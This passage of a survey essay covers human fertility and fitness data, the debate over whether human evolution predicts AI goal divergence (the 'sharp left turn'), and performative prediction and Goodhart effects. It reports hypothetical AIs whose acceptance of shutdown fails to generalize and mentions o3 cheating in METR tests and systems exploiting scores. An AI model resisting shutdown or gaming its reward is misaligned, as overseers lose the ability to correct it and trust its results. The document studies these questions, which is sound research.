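|---|---|
| School marks | +0.33 |
| Entering university | +0.96 |
| Family income | +0.21 |
| Number of children | −0.05 |
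| Number of grandchildren | −0.11 |
| Estimated long-term fitness | −0.12 |

The difference in number of children could be due to chance. The rest of the table shows that small families gave children a better start in life, but those children did not leave more descendants. Each child in a family of seven left at least as many descendants as each child in a family of two, so the parents of seven could expect more than three times as many.

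Goodman and colleagues found the same pattern in the number of children the Uppsala cohort had. Its members averaged 1.7 children, but estimated fitness kept rising with each additional child, even in the largest families. The correlation between number of children and estimated fitness was 0.84. Some of that correlation is inevitable because people without children score zero on both, so the continued rise is better evidence against the idea that having fewer children increases fitness in the long run.

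These results fit Kaplan's account, in which parents limit their families to help their children succeed and leave fewer descendants as a result. But they come from one part of one country over a prosperous and peaceful century, so they can't show whether inherited wealth would protect a family line in a famine or a war. The measure also leaves out help given to siblings, which inclusive fitness would count. However, to make up for having one fewer child, a person would have to help their siblings have two more, which can't be common when families are this small.

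### Births, survivors and population

UN DESA's *World Fertility 2024* (2025) puts the global average at 2.2 births per woman in 2024, down from about 5 in the 1960s. More than two-thirds of people live in countries where the rate is below 2.1, the level at which a population with low mortality roughly replaces itself. The rate is below 1 in China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine. The UN expects the global average to reach 2.1 in 2050, but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think humanity is probably below replacement already. The two estimates are closer than they look, because the replacement level is higher than 2.1 where more children die young.

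Over nearly the same period, the number of people more than tripled. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* gives 2.49 billion for 1950 and about 8.3 billion for 2026, and UN Geneva's *Growing or shrinking?* (2024) reports a projected peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Better medicine, sanitation and farming kept far more children alive. The modern period has been a great success for the human species if success is measured by the number of copies of its genes.

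Population growth doesn't show whether people's drives still promote their fitness. Selection depends on how well one inherited variant reproduces compared with the alternatives, and a population can grow while many of its members have far fewer children than they could raise. The answer also depends on the baseline. For most of the human past the population grew very slowly, so the average woman can't have had many more than two children who survived to reproduce, however many she bore. By that standard, a woman who raises two children today does about as well as her distant ancestors, and falls short only of what modern wealth and medicine would allow.

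Differences within a society also depend on the period. According to the economist Tom Vogl, more skilled parents had more children than others before fertility began to fall, and fewer once it did. Results can also depend on which generation researchers count, even within one study. In Uppsala, people from unskilled working-class families had lower estimated fitness than people from the highest-status families, by 0.10 standard deviations, but by 2009 they had more great-grandchildren, by 0.20. Their families had children at younger ages, so more of their great-grandchildren had already been born. Goodman and colleagues point out that in a population with fertility below replacement, shorter generations may only bring a family line to extinction sooner.

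### The wish for children and continuing selection

Many people want children for their own sake, and contraception doesn't satisfy that wish. Space Daily's *A UN survey of 14,000 adults suggests people aren't simply choosing smaller families* (2026) reports that one in five respondents expected to have fewer children than they wanted. The obstacles included cost, insecure work and fear of the future, so low birth rates partly reflect a drive that people can't act on. But most respondents thought two or three children ideal, according to Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis*. The Swedish data suggest that larger families would leave more descendants, so people want fewer children than would maximize their fitness.

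Sexual desire also still leads to many unplanned births. UNFPA estimates that roughly half of all pregnancies are unintended, so contraception has weakened the link between sex and reproduction but not eliminated it.

Natural selection still acts on humans. Where nearly all children survive, differences in reproduction come mostly from how many children people have and when. Studies that Goodman and colleagues cite find that selection favours having a first child earlier, in both traditional and modern societies. Contraception could also change which traits selection favours. If births depend more on wanting children and less on wanting sex, any genes that strengthen the wish for children should become more common.

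Birth rates will not necessarily recover. Arenberg and colleagues (2022) show in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that a group with high fertility may not keep growing if too few of its children have large families themselves. Suppose that women in such a group each raise four children, so that there are twice as many children as parents. The group grows by 20% per generation if 60% of the children go on to have equally large families within it, but shrinks by 20% if only 40% do.

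## The dispute over what human evolution shows about AI

Some AI researchers take the history of human drives as a warning about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses it in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, and his colleague Nate Soares makes it the central analogy of *A central AI alignment problem* (2022).

1. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness alone, but the people it produced want food, sex, status and much else, and hardly ever fitness itself.
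2. Those drives promoted fitness while people had few options. The gap became wide only after human capability had grown a great deal.
3. AI training resembles selection, because it reinforces whatever scores well without writing a goal into the system.
4. An AI may therefore acquire goals other than the one its developers trained it for, and the difference may stay hidden until the AI is very capable.

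Yudkowsky calls humans the only known case of an optimization process producing general intelligence. Human behavior came to diverge from genetic fitness, and he expects AI to diverge from its intended goals in the same way. By his estimate, farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year takeoff, and even farming did not break the link between behavior and fitness. The link broke near the end, when contraception and other new technology arrived in a burst. If AI capability grows as suddenly, he expects many safeguards to fail at about the same time.

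### The sharp left turn

Soares predicts that at some point an AI's capabilities will start to work far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, while its alignment will not. He calls this the *sharp left turn*. He imagines a company whose AI follows instructions in video games, lets certain characters shut it down and answers moral questions correctly. After the turn, its habits of accurate thinking carry over to the real world, but its acceptance of being shut down does not. The AI does not have to redesign itself for this to happen, since humans surpassed other animals without redesigning their brains.

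Soares and Yudkowsky also have an explanation that doesn't depend on evolution. Accurate thinking helps with almost any goal, so many kinds of training teach it, and real-world failures keep correcting mistaken beliefs. For example, an engineer with false beliefs about steel will see bridges fall. But if a goal matched the intended one in every training case and differs from it elsewhere, no similar feedback corrects it.

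The prediction has two parts, a sudden jump in capability and a failure of alignment, and either could happen without the other. A proxy can separate from the intended goal even if capability grows slowly, and a sudden jump would do little harm if the AI's goals were right. Some of the objections below concern only the jump.

Soares doesn't count AIs' correct answers to moral questions as evidence against him, because he expects such answers before the turn. He admits this is inconvenient, since people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late. A better theory of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing AIs pass certain capability levels without a turn, though he can't specify those levels in advance.

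### Whether selection had a single target

Kaj Sotala objected in 2023 that fitness is a measure of selection, not its target. In his example, a breeder who likes pale moths starts with 100 moths and lets all the pale ones breed, along with three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. Each copy of the gene variant for paleness then leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the variant for darkness leaves 32.5. These figures are the variants' fitnesses, and they measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths, but the breeder is selecting for paleness.

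The traits that natural selection favours can change. When soot darkened English cities, dark moths became harder for birds to see and grew more common, until cleaner air reversed the trend. Sotala argues that selection gave humans many separate desires, including care for their children, and that people still have them. In a 2022 survey he cites, only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. An AI trained steadily toward one target might keep to it even better.

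*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the related point that evolution is not a person and has no goals, but concedes that the argument doesn't need it to have any. Fitness can be treated as the counterpart of the loss function, the number that training reduces. The claim is then only that selection by some measure need not produce a mind that cares about that measure.

One of Sotala's critics accepted most of his facts and still thought the analogy worked. Some drives, such as the urge to breathe, practically determine what a person does, but curiosity, altruism and the fear of death leave people to work out how to act. These drives can therefore lead to entirely new actions when people's options change. For example, nobody could eradicate a disease for most of history, but once it became possible, people eradicated smallpox out of motives that humans have always had.

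Sotala agrees that behaviour may drift some unknown distance from what selection favoured, but he denies that human evolution shows AI will drift catastrophically far by default. He argues that an ancient Greek would have understood the wish to end a disease, and that people would mostly be happy with an AI whose drives carried over to new situations just as recognizably.

Another critic pointed out that hardly any men donate to sperm banks, though a donor can have hundreds of children with very little effort. Sotala answered that there were no sperm banks when selection shaped human drives. That explains the behaviour, but in saying so Sotala also concedes the critics' premise that selection under one set of conditions did not secure fitness under another.

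Much of this disagreement is about whether to compare the drives that evolution gave humans or the effect of those drives on fitness. The drives have lasted, but their effect on fitness has changed. A developer who rewards high ratings in order to get good answers cares about the effect of seeking high ratings, so an AI that kept seeking them after they stopped indicating good answers would be a failure, even if it still pursued what its training rewarded.

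### What caused humanity's leap

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope attributes the jump in human capability to a peculiarity of evolution. An animal's brain makes perhaps two updates a second, or more than a billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution updates the genes once. Nearly everything the animal has learned is lost when it dies. Once human culture could pass on even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than genes changed.

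AI developers don't throw away a billion steps of learning for every step they keep, so Pope doesn't think an AI could make a similar leap by keeping learning that is now wasted. He still thinks AI could improve very fast, for example by doing AI research or refining its own training data. But he argues that this would be a different process, and that the human leap is no evidence about whether AI would stay aligned through it.

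Zvi Mowshowitz replied that an event can still be informative when its cause is known. He argued that if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously pursued fitness, everyone would find that reassuring, so the actual history should be at least somewhat worrying. Pope answered that such a world is close to impossible, and that the human leap was nearly certain whether or not optimization generally tends to produce leaps.

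How strongly the human leap suggests a general tendency toward such leaps depends on how sure one is of what caused it. Suppose someone starts out giving the tendency a 50% chance of existing, and thinks it would certainly have produced the human leap. If culture had an 80% chance of producing the leap without the tendency, the leap raises the probability of the tendency only to 56%. If culture had a 20% chance, the probability rises to 83%.

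Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, doubts that anyone can be so sure of the cause. Animals already pass on some of what they learn through teaching and imitation, and beavers leave dams to their descendants. About a tenth of the neurons in parts of the monkey cortex respond both when a monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing. Since animals can already pass on learning, it would be odd if evolution had left such a large gain unused.

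Kulveit suggests that culture may have begun a second evolutionary search, which discovered inventions such as fire and symbolic language. A reader objected that animals can't transmit much general knowledge without language. Kulveit replied that language is the sort of invention that could cause a sudden jump. He is also sceptical of people who draw strong conclusions from evolution in the other direction, so his argument weakens Pope's case but gives little support to Soares's.

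Pope's argument about goals is more relevant here. He argues that every child learns afresh from the pleasures and pains of its own surroundings, so modern humans are not ancient humans who were trained on the savannah and then released into cities. A child who grows up with ice cream learns to want it because the taste rewards eating it. In AI terms, this is a new training run with the same reward in a different environment, so it is poor evidence about how a single trained system behaves after its environment changes.

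Mowshowitz found little comfort in this, because developers also keep training new systems on new data with new methods. Pope replied that an AI's alignment can only come from its training, which developers choose. If he is right, the human case is still an example of a proxy that worked until the options changed, but it is closer to the flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues studied than to a mind whose goals generalize badly.

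### Population growth as success

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. There are about 8 billion humans and at most 300,000 chimpanzees, so humans outnumber these close relatives by more than 25,000 to one. Cannell argues that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, there might be ruins left by intelligent species that died out, but nobody has found any.

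A critic objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, whatever happens to the total. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours but lowers everyone's fertility as it spreads will take over the population, even if it eventually drives the species extinct. Cannell considers such details irrelevant because humans are far from extinct by any reasonable measure, while the people who use the analogy predict that AI will reduce human values to nothing.

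A year earlier, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares had discussed how far humans care about fitness. He observes that people love their children, but few would love them less if the children's DNA were replaced with something that worked as well. Few would also give up their enjoyment of beautiful scenery for a mechanical calculation that served fitness better. Soares thinks that if an AI cared about human good only in the way people care about fitness, stronger optimization would increase the mismatch and leave a future with little of value. He acknowledges that this claim is more controversial than the claim that humans don't maximize fitness.

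Population growth shows that human drives can diverge from fitness without quickly destroying what they used to promote. But human survival is a low standard for judging AI, since people could survive in a world they would hate.

### Which parts of the analogy fit

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to offer detailed lessons. He proposes a different set of correspondences.

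| Human case | AI development |
|---|---|
| Evolution | At most, an automated search over a few settings |
| The genome | The code for training and running the AI |
| Innate drives, such as hunger | The reward function |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| An adult | A trained AI that may go on learning |

An AI's designer has no real counterpart in human evolution, so Byrnes invents one called Ev, a demigod who wants humans to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, an aversion to injury and a taste for sugar. She tests the design in Africa 100,000 years ago, finds that it works, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds people drinking cola, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Although she designed every drive herself, she didn't foresee what people would do with them.

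Pope rejects versions of the analogy in which programmers play the role of evolution, because programmers choose their designs for quite different reasons. This objection matters less for Byrnes's story, which is about how hard it is to predict what a learner will want once it can transform its surroundings. However, Ev is fictional, so the story illustrates this difficulty but doesn't show how great it is.

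The story also leaves out advantages that real developers have. They can test an AI in artificial situations, examine its internal states and correct it while it works, whereas Ev was away for 100,000 years. Byrnes agrees that close supervision would make a considerable difference. He is concerned about AIs that come up with ideas, judge them and build on the results without people. Each discovery would give such an AI new options, which would change the situations it faces faster than people could check its current goals. In January 2025, he thought that publicly available models did not work this way to any significant degree. The analogy therefore fits better the longer an AI learns and acts on its own and the less closely people monitor it.

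### Whether alignment generalizes further than capability

Beren Millidge takes the opposite view to Soares in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), arguing that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Small children know what they want long before they can get it. Reward models are often small additions to a much larger language model, and the text that language models learn from is full of discussion of human values. An AI that isn't sure whether something is good can also assume it is bad, but such caution would be far less useful for working out how to do things.

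Byrnes gives an example that favours this side. A person can be firmly against making a super-plague without having any idea how to make one. The same attitude in an AI would apply to methods that nobody has discovered yet.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* replies that AIs being confused about what their supervisors want was never the main danger. Training favours simple solutions, which helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations, but the paper argues that this does much less for aligned behaviour. Soares makes a similar point about animals. Chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that doesn't make a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence any more likely to give up its hunger for the sake of fitness.

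Experiments on language models support Millidge's view that a model can understand what people intend, but also his critics' view that it may not act accordingly. In METR's tests, o3 cheated even though it could tell that the user didn't intend this. Millidge acknowledges that a policy optimized directly and without restraint against a reward model may find errors in it, as happened in the experiments on overoptimization. He also says that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an AI, as opposed to teaching it what they are.

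The claim that alignment generalizes further than capabilities is plausible for an AI that already wants to do what people want, because it could apply its understanding of them to new situations. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that training will produce such an AI, and the fact that outcomes are easy to judge doesn't show that it will.

### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Its examples include birth control and sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies the taste for sugar without providing energy. They conclude that the link between what an AI is trained for and what it comes to care about would be complicated, that engineers could not predict it, and that it might be unpredictable even in principle.

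The philosopher William MacAskill agrees that evolution shows that training for something doesn't guarantee it in new circumstances, but he considers evolution a bad guide to how difficult alignment is. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes a closer comparison. Unlike natural selection, which has no intended result, a breeder who wants gentle dogs can watch how each dog behaves, choose parents accordingly and change course when something goes wrong. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had raised the analogy with selective breeding before the book appeared.

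Dog breeding is a good reply to the claim that training can't shape motives at all, because people have bred dogs that are friendly as well as obedient. It is less helpful on the sharp left turn, because breeders have never had to find out whether a dog's friendliness would survive if the dog became smarter than they are. Breeders also see only a dog's behaviour, not its motives.

Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by the founders of an AI company, argues that the book relies on parables and offers no theory that data could refute. That criticism has some force, because Soares names few observations that would change his mind. But a claim that is hard to test can still be true, and the argument that the world corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals is more than a parable.

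In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist objects that developers constantly train systems for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. The experiments described earlier only partly support this, because some of the trained systems also learned to exploit the score.

### What one case can establish

Human evolution shows that strong selection for a result can produce minds that don't pursue it, and that this mismatch may matter little until those minds have new options. This one example is enough to refute the claim that training on the right target must produce the right goal.

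One example is a poor basis for estimating how often such divergence happens. Suppose AI training were the same kind of process as evolution, which Pope and Byrnes both dispute, and that every possible frequency of divergence seemed equally likely at the outset. After one case of divergence, there would be a 95% probability that the frequency was between about 16% and 99%. The number of cases also depends on which ones are relevant. Kulveit remarks that evolution kept the brains of all other species mostly aligned, while Yudkowsky excludes those species because none developed general intelligence.

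How likely an AI is to diverge from its intended goal depends on factors such as how closely the reward matches that goal, whether training covers the situations that matter, and whether people can still correct the system after it finds new options. Human history can't settle these questions, but experiments on AI systems can vary all of these factors directly. Soares would give little weight to good results from systems that haven't yet made the turn. He may be right, but the human case still doesn't show how likely AI systems are to diverge.

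## How using a model changes the data it was built on

In most of the experiments described so far, the environment stayed the same while a system searched harder or became more capable. Once a system is in use, people react to it, and their reactions alone may break a relationship that its designers measured correctly. Economists developed a theory of this problem in the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers developed another in 2020.

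### Observing a proxy and changing it

Suppose children score 2 points higher on a reading test for every ten books in their home. A government sends ten books to every home to improve reading. If the link exists only because parents who love reading both buy books and read aloud to their children, the gift won't raise scores. If a quarter of the link is due to the books themselves, scores will rise by half a point. The correlation was real in both cases, and a school could have used it to guess which children needed help.

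The government has confused two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[V\mid \mathrm{do}(U=u)].$$

Causal Goodhart failure happens when a decision-maker needs to know the average value of the goal *V* after somebody sets the proxy *U* to *u*, but has measured only the average value of *V* in cases where *U* happened to equal *u*. The forum post *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* describes Goodhart failures in general as changing one variable and wrongly expecting another to follow as past data suggest.

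The two averages can differ for several reasons. The goal may affect the proxy but not the reverse, as when knowledge raises test scores but altering an answer sheet doesn't raise knowledge. A third factor may cause both, as the parents' love of reading does in the example of the books. The link can also depend on how people already act. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a case in which patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because they had received more aggressive care. A hospital that used the prediction to treat them less aggressively would have removed the reason it was true.

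Even a pure forecast can become one of the causes of the outcome it predicts, so *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the release of a predictive model as an intervention. Data from before the release do not reflect this influence.

### The Lucas critique

In the early 1970s, economists used large statistical models, fitted to past data, to advise governments. They compared policies by changing the policy in the model and calculating the result. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas objected that the fitted equations summarize people's decisions, which depend on what policy they expect. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes the standard method as letting the policy rule change without letting expectations respond.

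His main target was the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. A. W. Phillips had found in 1958 that wages in Britain rose faster when unemployment was low, and many economists concluded that a government could buy lower unemployment with higher inflation. A simple model shows what can go wrong. Let unemployment *u*, in percent, be 5 minus half of unexpected inflation:

$$u=5-\tfrac12(\pi-\pi^e),$$

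where *π* is inflation and *π*ᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed on wages. If prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper for firms, and they hire more people.

For decades, inflation has varied a little around 2%, and people have expected 2%. An economist who plots the data finds the line *u* = 6 − ½*π*, which predicts 3% unemployment at 6% inflation. The government raises inflation to 6%, and unemployment falls to 3% in the first year. Workers then start to expect 6% and ask for higher wages, and unemployment returns to its old rate of 5%, but inflation is still 6%. If people always expect last year's rate, the government can hold unemployment at 3% only by raising inflation to 6%, then 10%, then 14%.

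### Structural relationships

Economists call a relationship *structural* if it stays the same when policy changes. In the example, the 5 and the ½ are structural by assumption, but the 6 in the economist's line is not. It equals 5 plus half of expected inflation, so it rises to 8 when people expect 6% inflation.

The old data could not have revealed this, because the two equations give identical predictions while people expect 2%. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, credits the economist Thomas Sargent with the sharpest statement of the general point, that two equations can fit the same data equally well and differ only in which one still holds after a change of policy. More data from the same period would not help, just as watching the two head teachers for a decade with the answer sheets locked away would not reveal the difference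 between them. Data from several past policies are more useful because they can refute the claim that a relationship is structural, but they can't prove that it will hold under a policy nobody has tried.

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) applies the argument to AI systems that learn to predict how an environment responds to actions. A system that has learned how an economy responds to each action can predict the effect of a new policy by substituting it for the old one. A system that has learned only the combined pattern of policy and response will be wrong under the new policy, as the black-box learners tested in the paper were. However, separating the response from the policy relies on preferences and technology not changing with the policy, and even then the separation is exact for only some variables.

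### How much the critique matters in practice

Economists disagree about how large these effects are. Vansteenberghe's survey contrasts Jesper Lindé, who argued in 2001 that the usual test can't detect the problem in samples as small as those economists have, with Glenn Rudebusch, who found in 2005 that the critique was of modest importance for models of monetary policy. Rudebusch thought it unlikely that a weak test explained his result. In 2003, Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer compared models across past changes in policy and found that some models that included people's expectations were less stable than simpler ones that relied on past values. Including expectations in a model therefore doesn't make it structural, because it may describe those expectations incorrectly.

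The flattening of the Phillips curve may be an example of the critique. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro argued in 2020 that the measured slope becomes flatter as a central bank gets better at stabilizing inflation. Similarly, if a good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by making the boiler burn more fuel on cold days, the records show no link between fuel and room temperature. The room would still get cold if someone switched off the boiler. Records can also lack the most important events. Nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, where the United States keeps much of its gold, so its history contains no evidence that the guards prevent robberies.

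A policy change is less likely to disrupt the relationships in past data if it is small and brief. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that people take a long time to notice a modest change in policy, so past relationships can still predict its effects. In the example above, a single year of 2.5% inflation would look like ordinary variation. Few people would revise their expectations, so unemployment would fall to 4.75%, as the old line predicts.

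### Performative prediction

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the model in use. They write *D*(*θ*) for the distribution that results from using a model with parameters *θ*, and define the model's *performative risk* as its average loss on that distribution:

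$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

The loss *ℓ* usually measures error. The parameters appear twice in the formula because they determine both the predictions and the data.

A model is performatively *optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of any model. It is performatively *stable* if no other model would do better on the data its own use produces, so that retraining on that data returns the same model. Developers can check stability with data they already have, but to check optimality they would need to know what data every other model would have produced.

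Whether a published forecast can come true is a much older question. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasts defeat themselves because people act on them. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that at least one forecast can come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give a simple version of the proof in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, the outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. Because the outcome changes continuously, it must equal the forecast for some forecast in that range.

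### When retraining settles

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Consider a video service that predicts how many minutes a week people will spend on a series, and promotes the series more when the prediction is higher. If the prediction is *θ*, people watch 10 + *eθ* minutes on average, where *e* is the model's influence. Retraining sets the next prediction to the average just observed, so

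$$\theta_{t+1}=10+e\,\theta_t.$$

| Influence *e* | Successive predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| −0.5 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles at about 6.7 |
| 1 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | Never settles |
| 1.2 | 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | Never settles |

A negative *e* describes a self-defeating prediction, such as a forecast of heavy traffic that sends drivers elsewhere. Each round of retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from the stable value, 10/(1 − *e*), by *e*, so the predictions settle if *e* is between −1 and 1. With *e* = 1.2, the formula gives a stable value of −50 minutes, which is meaningless here, and retraining moves the predictions away from it.

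Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here *ε* limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. The loss has a curvature of at least *γ*, so it rises steeply enough on either side of its minimum to keep the best model from moving far when the data shift. The constant *β* limits how much a change in the data or the parameters can alter the slope of the loss. For squared error in the video example, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so the condition reduces to an influence below 1. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds leave less than a thousandth of the original distance.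 *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that full convergence takes infinitely many rounds, so developers stop once the updates are small enough.

If any one of the assumptions fails, retraining may never converge. For example, a school might give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of failing is above one-half. No single prediction would then be stable for a student who passes only with help. The model predicts failure, so the student gets help and passes. The retrained model predicts a pass, so the student gets no help and fails, and the cycle repeats. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), sudden jumps in the data are common wherever people act on a threshold.

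Perdomo and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who change details such as their number of open credit lines to improve their scores. The applicants' data were real, but the researchers chose how strongly they responded to the model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the response was weak and diverged when it was strong.

### Wider use and performative power

The influence *e* can grow even if the model stays the same. In the video example, if people who use the service watch 1.25 extra minutes for each minute predicted and nobody else responds, *e* is 1.25 times the share of viewers who use the service. The average before the release was 10 minutes, so the first prediction is 10.

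| Share of viewers using the service | Influence *e* | Average minutes after the first prediction | Where retraining settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.1 | 11 | 11.1 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 15 | 20 |
| 72% | 0.9 | 19 | 100 |
| 88% | 1.1 | 21 | Nowhere |

A trial with 8% of viewers would look reassuring, since the prediction would be off by one minute and a single round of retraining would reduce the error to 0.1 minutes. At 88%, with the same model and the same viewers, the predictions would never settle, however often the model was retrained. Wider use alone can therefore stop a model that fits past data well from predicting accurately. The model's influence may grow faster than its use if people recommend series to their friends.

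A firm's influence over people also depends on the structure of its market. *Performative Power* (2022) defines a firm's performative power as how much its participants change in response to what it does, such as updating a model. A monopoly can have a great deal of this power, especially if it can tailor its decisions to each person. Two firms competing with perfectly interchangeable services may have none, because people can leave instead of adapting. A firm with little performative power can't do better than ordinary training on the data it observes, but one with a lot can also reduce its errors by changing people, so its performance on past data is a weaker guide to what its model will do.

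### Accurate predictions that serve the goal badly

Suppose that 10% of a bank's borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises the rate enough to add half a percentage point of defaults. As in the video example with *e* = 0.5, retraining settles at 20, where the bank predicts that 20% will default and 20% do. The bank sees no error in its data and so has no reason to change the model, although the model has caused half of the defaults. If the bank had charged everyone the ordinary rate, as if the predicted risk were zero, only 10% would have defaulted. But that prediction would have been 10 points too low, and retraining would have pushed both the prediction and the defaults up to 20%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

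Looking for the optimal model instead of a stable one would help in this case, because defaults are easier to predict when they are rarer. It doesn't solve the problem in general, because the loss still measures only accuracy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce performative risk. *Learning* means predicting the current data better, and *steering* means changing the data to make them easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin that lands heads more often when the model predicts a higher chance of heads. In one version, the stable model predicts a 72.2% chance of heads, which is exactly right. The optimal model predicts 75%, although the true chance is then only 72.5%. Its average error is still slightly lower, because a more biased coin is easier to predict.

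Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how far accuracy and usefulness can diverge. He proves that a forecaster who may choose at random between predictions can always make accurate ones, however people respond. He then constructs a case where accurate predictions are the worst choice. An event becomes 1 percentage point more likely than predicted if the prediction is at most 50%, and 1 point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and slightly more is right on average and has almost no error on the usual tests of calibration. But the event is then as unpredictable as a coin flip, and the average squared error is about 0.25. Always predicting 0% or always predicting 100% would reduce that error to 0.01.

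The two best predictions in this example are also equally accurate. If the event is an illness, accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the prediction that leaves 1% of people ill to the one that leaves 99% ill. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that a loss can also reward favourable outcomes. The designers then have to specify the intended goal, a difficulty they may have hoped to avoid by asking only for accuracy.

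Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond weakly to the model and the loss meets certain conditions. But the bound on the distance can be too loose to rule out a poor stable model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a problem where retraining converges to the stable model with the highest possible performative risk. The same can happen to a business that produces *θ* units at a cost of *θ*²/2 and sells each for 0.8*θ*, because the product is more useful when more people have it. At an output of 1, the price is 0.8 and the profit is 0.3. If the price stayed at 0.8, cutting output to 0.8 would raise the profit to 0.32. Instead, the cut lowers the price to 0.64 and the profit to 0.19. If the business keeps choosing the best output for the latest price, output and profit shrink toward zero.

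### People who adapt to a score

In most of the examples so far, people responded to predictions without trying to change them. Charles Goodhart returned to the subject of his law to study people who do try. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, consider a model trained on clean data that later faces people who can alter their own measurements at a cost. Suppose a score rises by *b* for each unit of some feature, and changing that feature by *m* units costs a person *cm*²/2. The person gains *bm* in score, so the best change is *m* = *b*/*c*, which raises the score by

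$$\frac{b^2}{c}.$$

Over several features, the total distortion is proportional to the sum of the squared slopes, so halving one slope reduces that feature's contribution by three-quarters. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, penalizes this sum. Statisticians use it to keep a model from fitting noise, but here it also makes manipulation less rewarding. If the effort or expense of changing a feature rises so steeply that people change it by a nearly fixed amount whatever its slope, the distortion is instead proportional to the size of the slope. Another standard method, the Lasso, penalizes the sum of these sizes.

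These penalties are wrong if the cost of changing a feature depends on the percentage change. When costs are known, Hennessy and Goodhart propose testing each candidate model on the training data, altered as people would alter it in response to that model. Developers seldom know the costs, though, and they may differ between people. If everyone had the same costs, all scores would rise by the same amount and the ranking would not change, but the ranking becomes less accurate when some people can manipulate their features at lower cost than others.

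### Retraining under strong influence

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when a model's influence is too strong for ordinary retraining to settle. He assumes that the outcome has a part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, which he calls the stable signal. In the video example, the stable signal is the 10 minutes. He adds a penalty of strength *δ* on large predictions, which changes the update to

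$$\theta_{t+1}=\frac{10+e\,\theta_t}{1+\delta}.$$

The prediction settles whenever the size of *e* is below 1 + *δ*, so a strong enough penalty can stabilize it however large its influence. With *e* = 1.2 and *δ* = 0.5, it settles at 33.3 minutes, which is wrong because people then watch for 50. But the prediction for a second series with a stable signal of 5 minutes settles at 16.7, so the service still ranks the two correctly. Hardt concludes that retraining can preserve the ranking of alternatives even when it doesn't preserve the absolute numbers.

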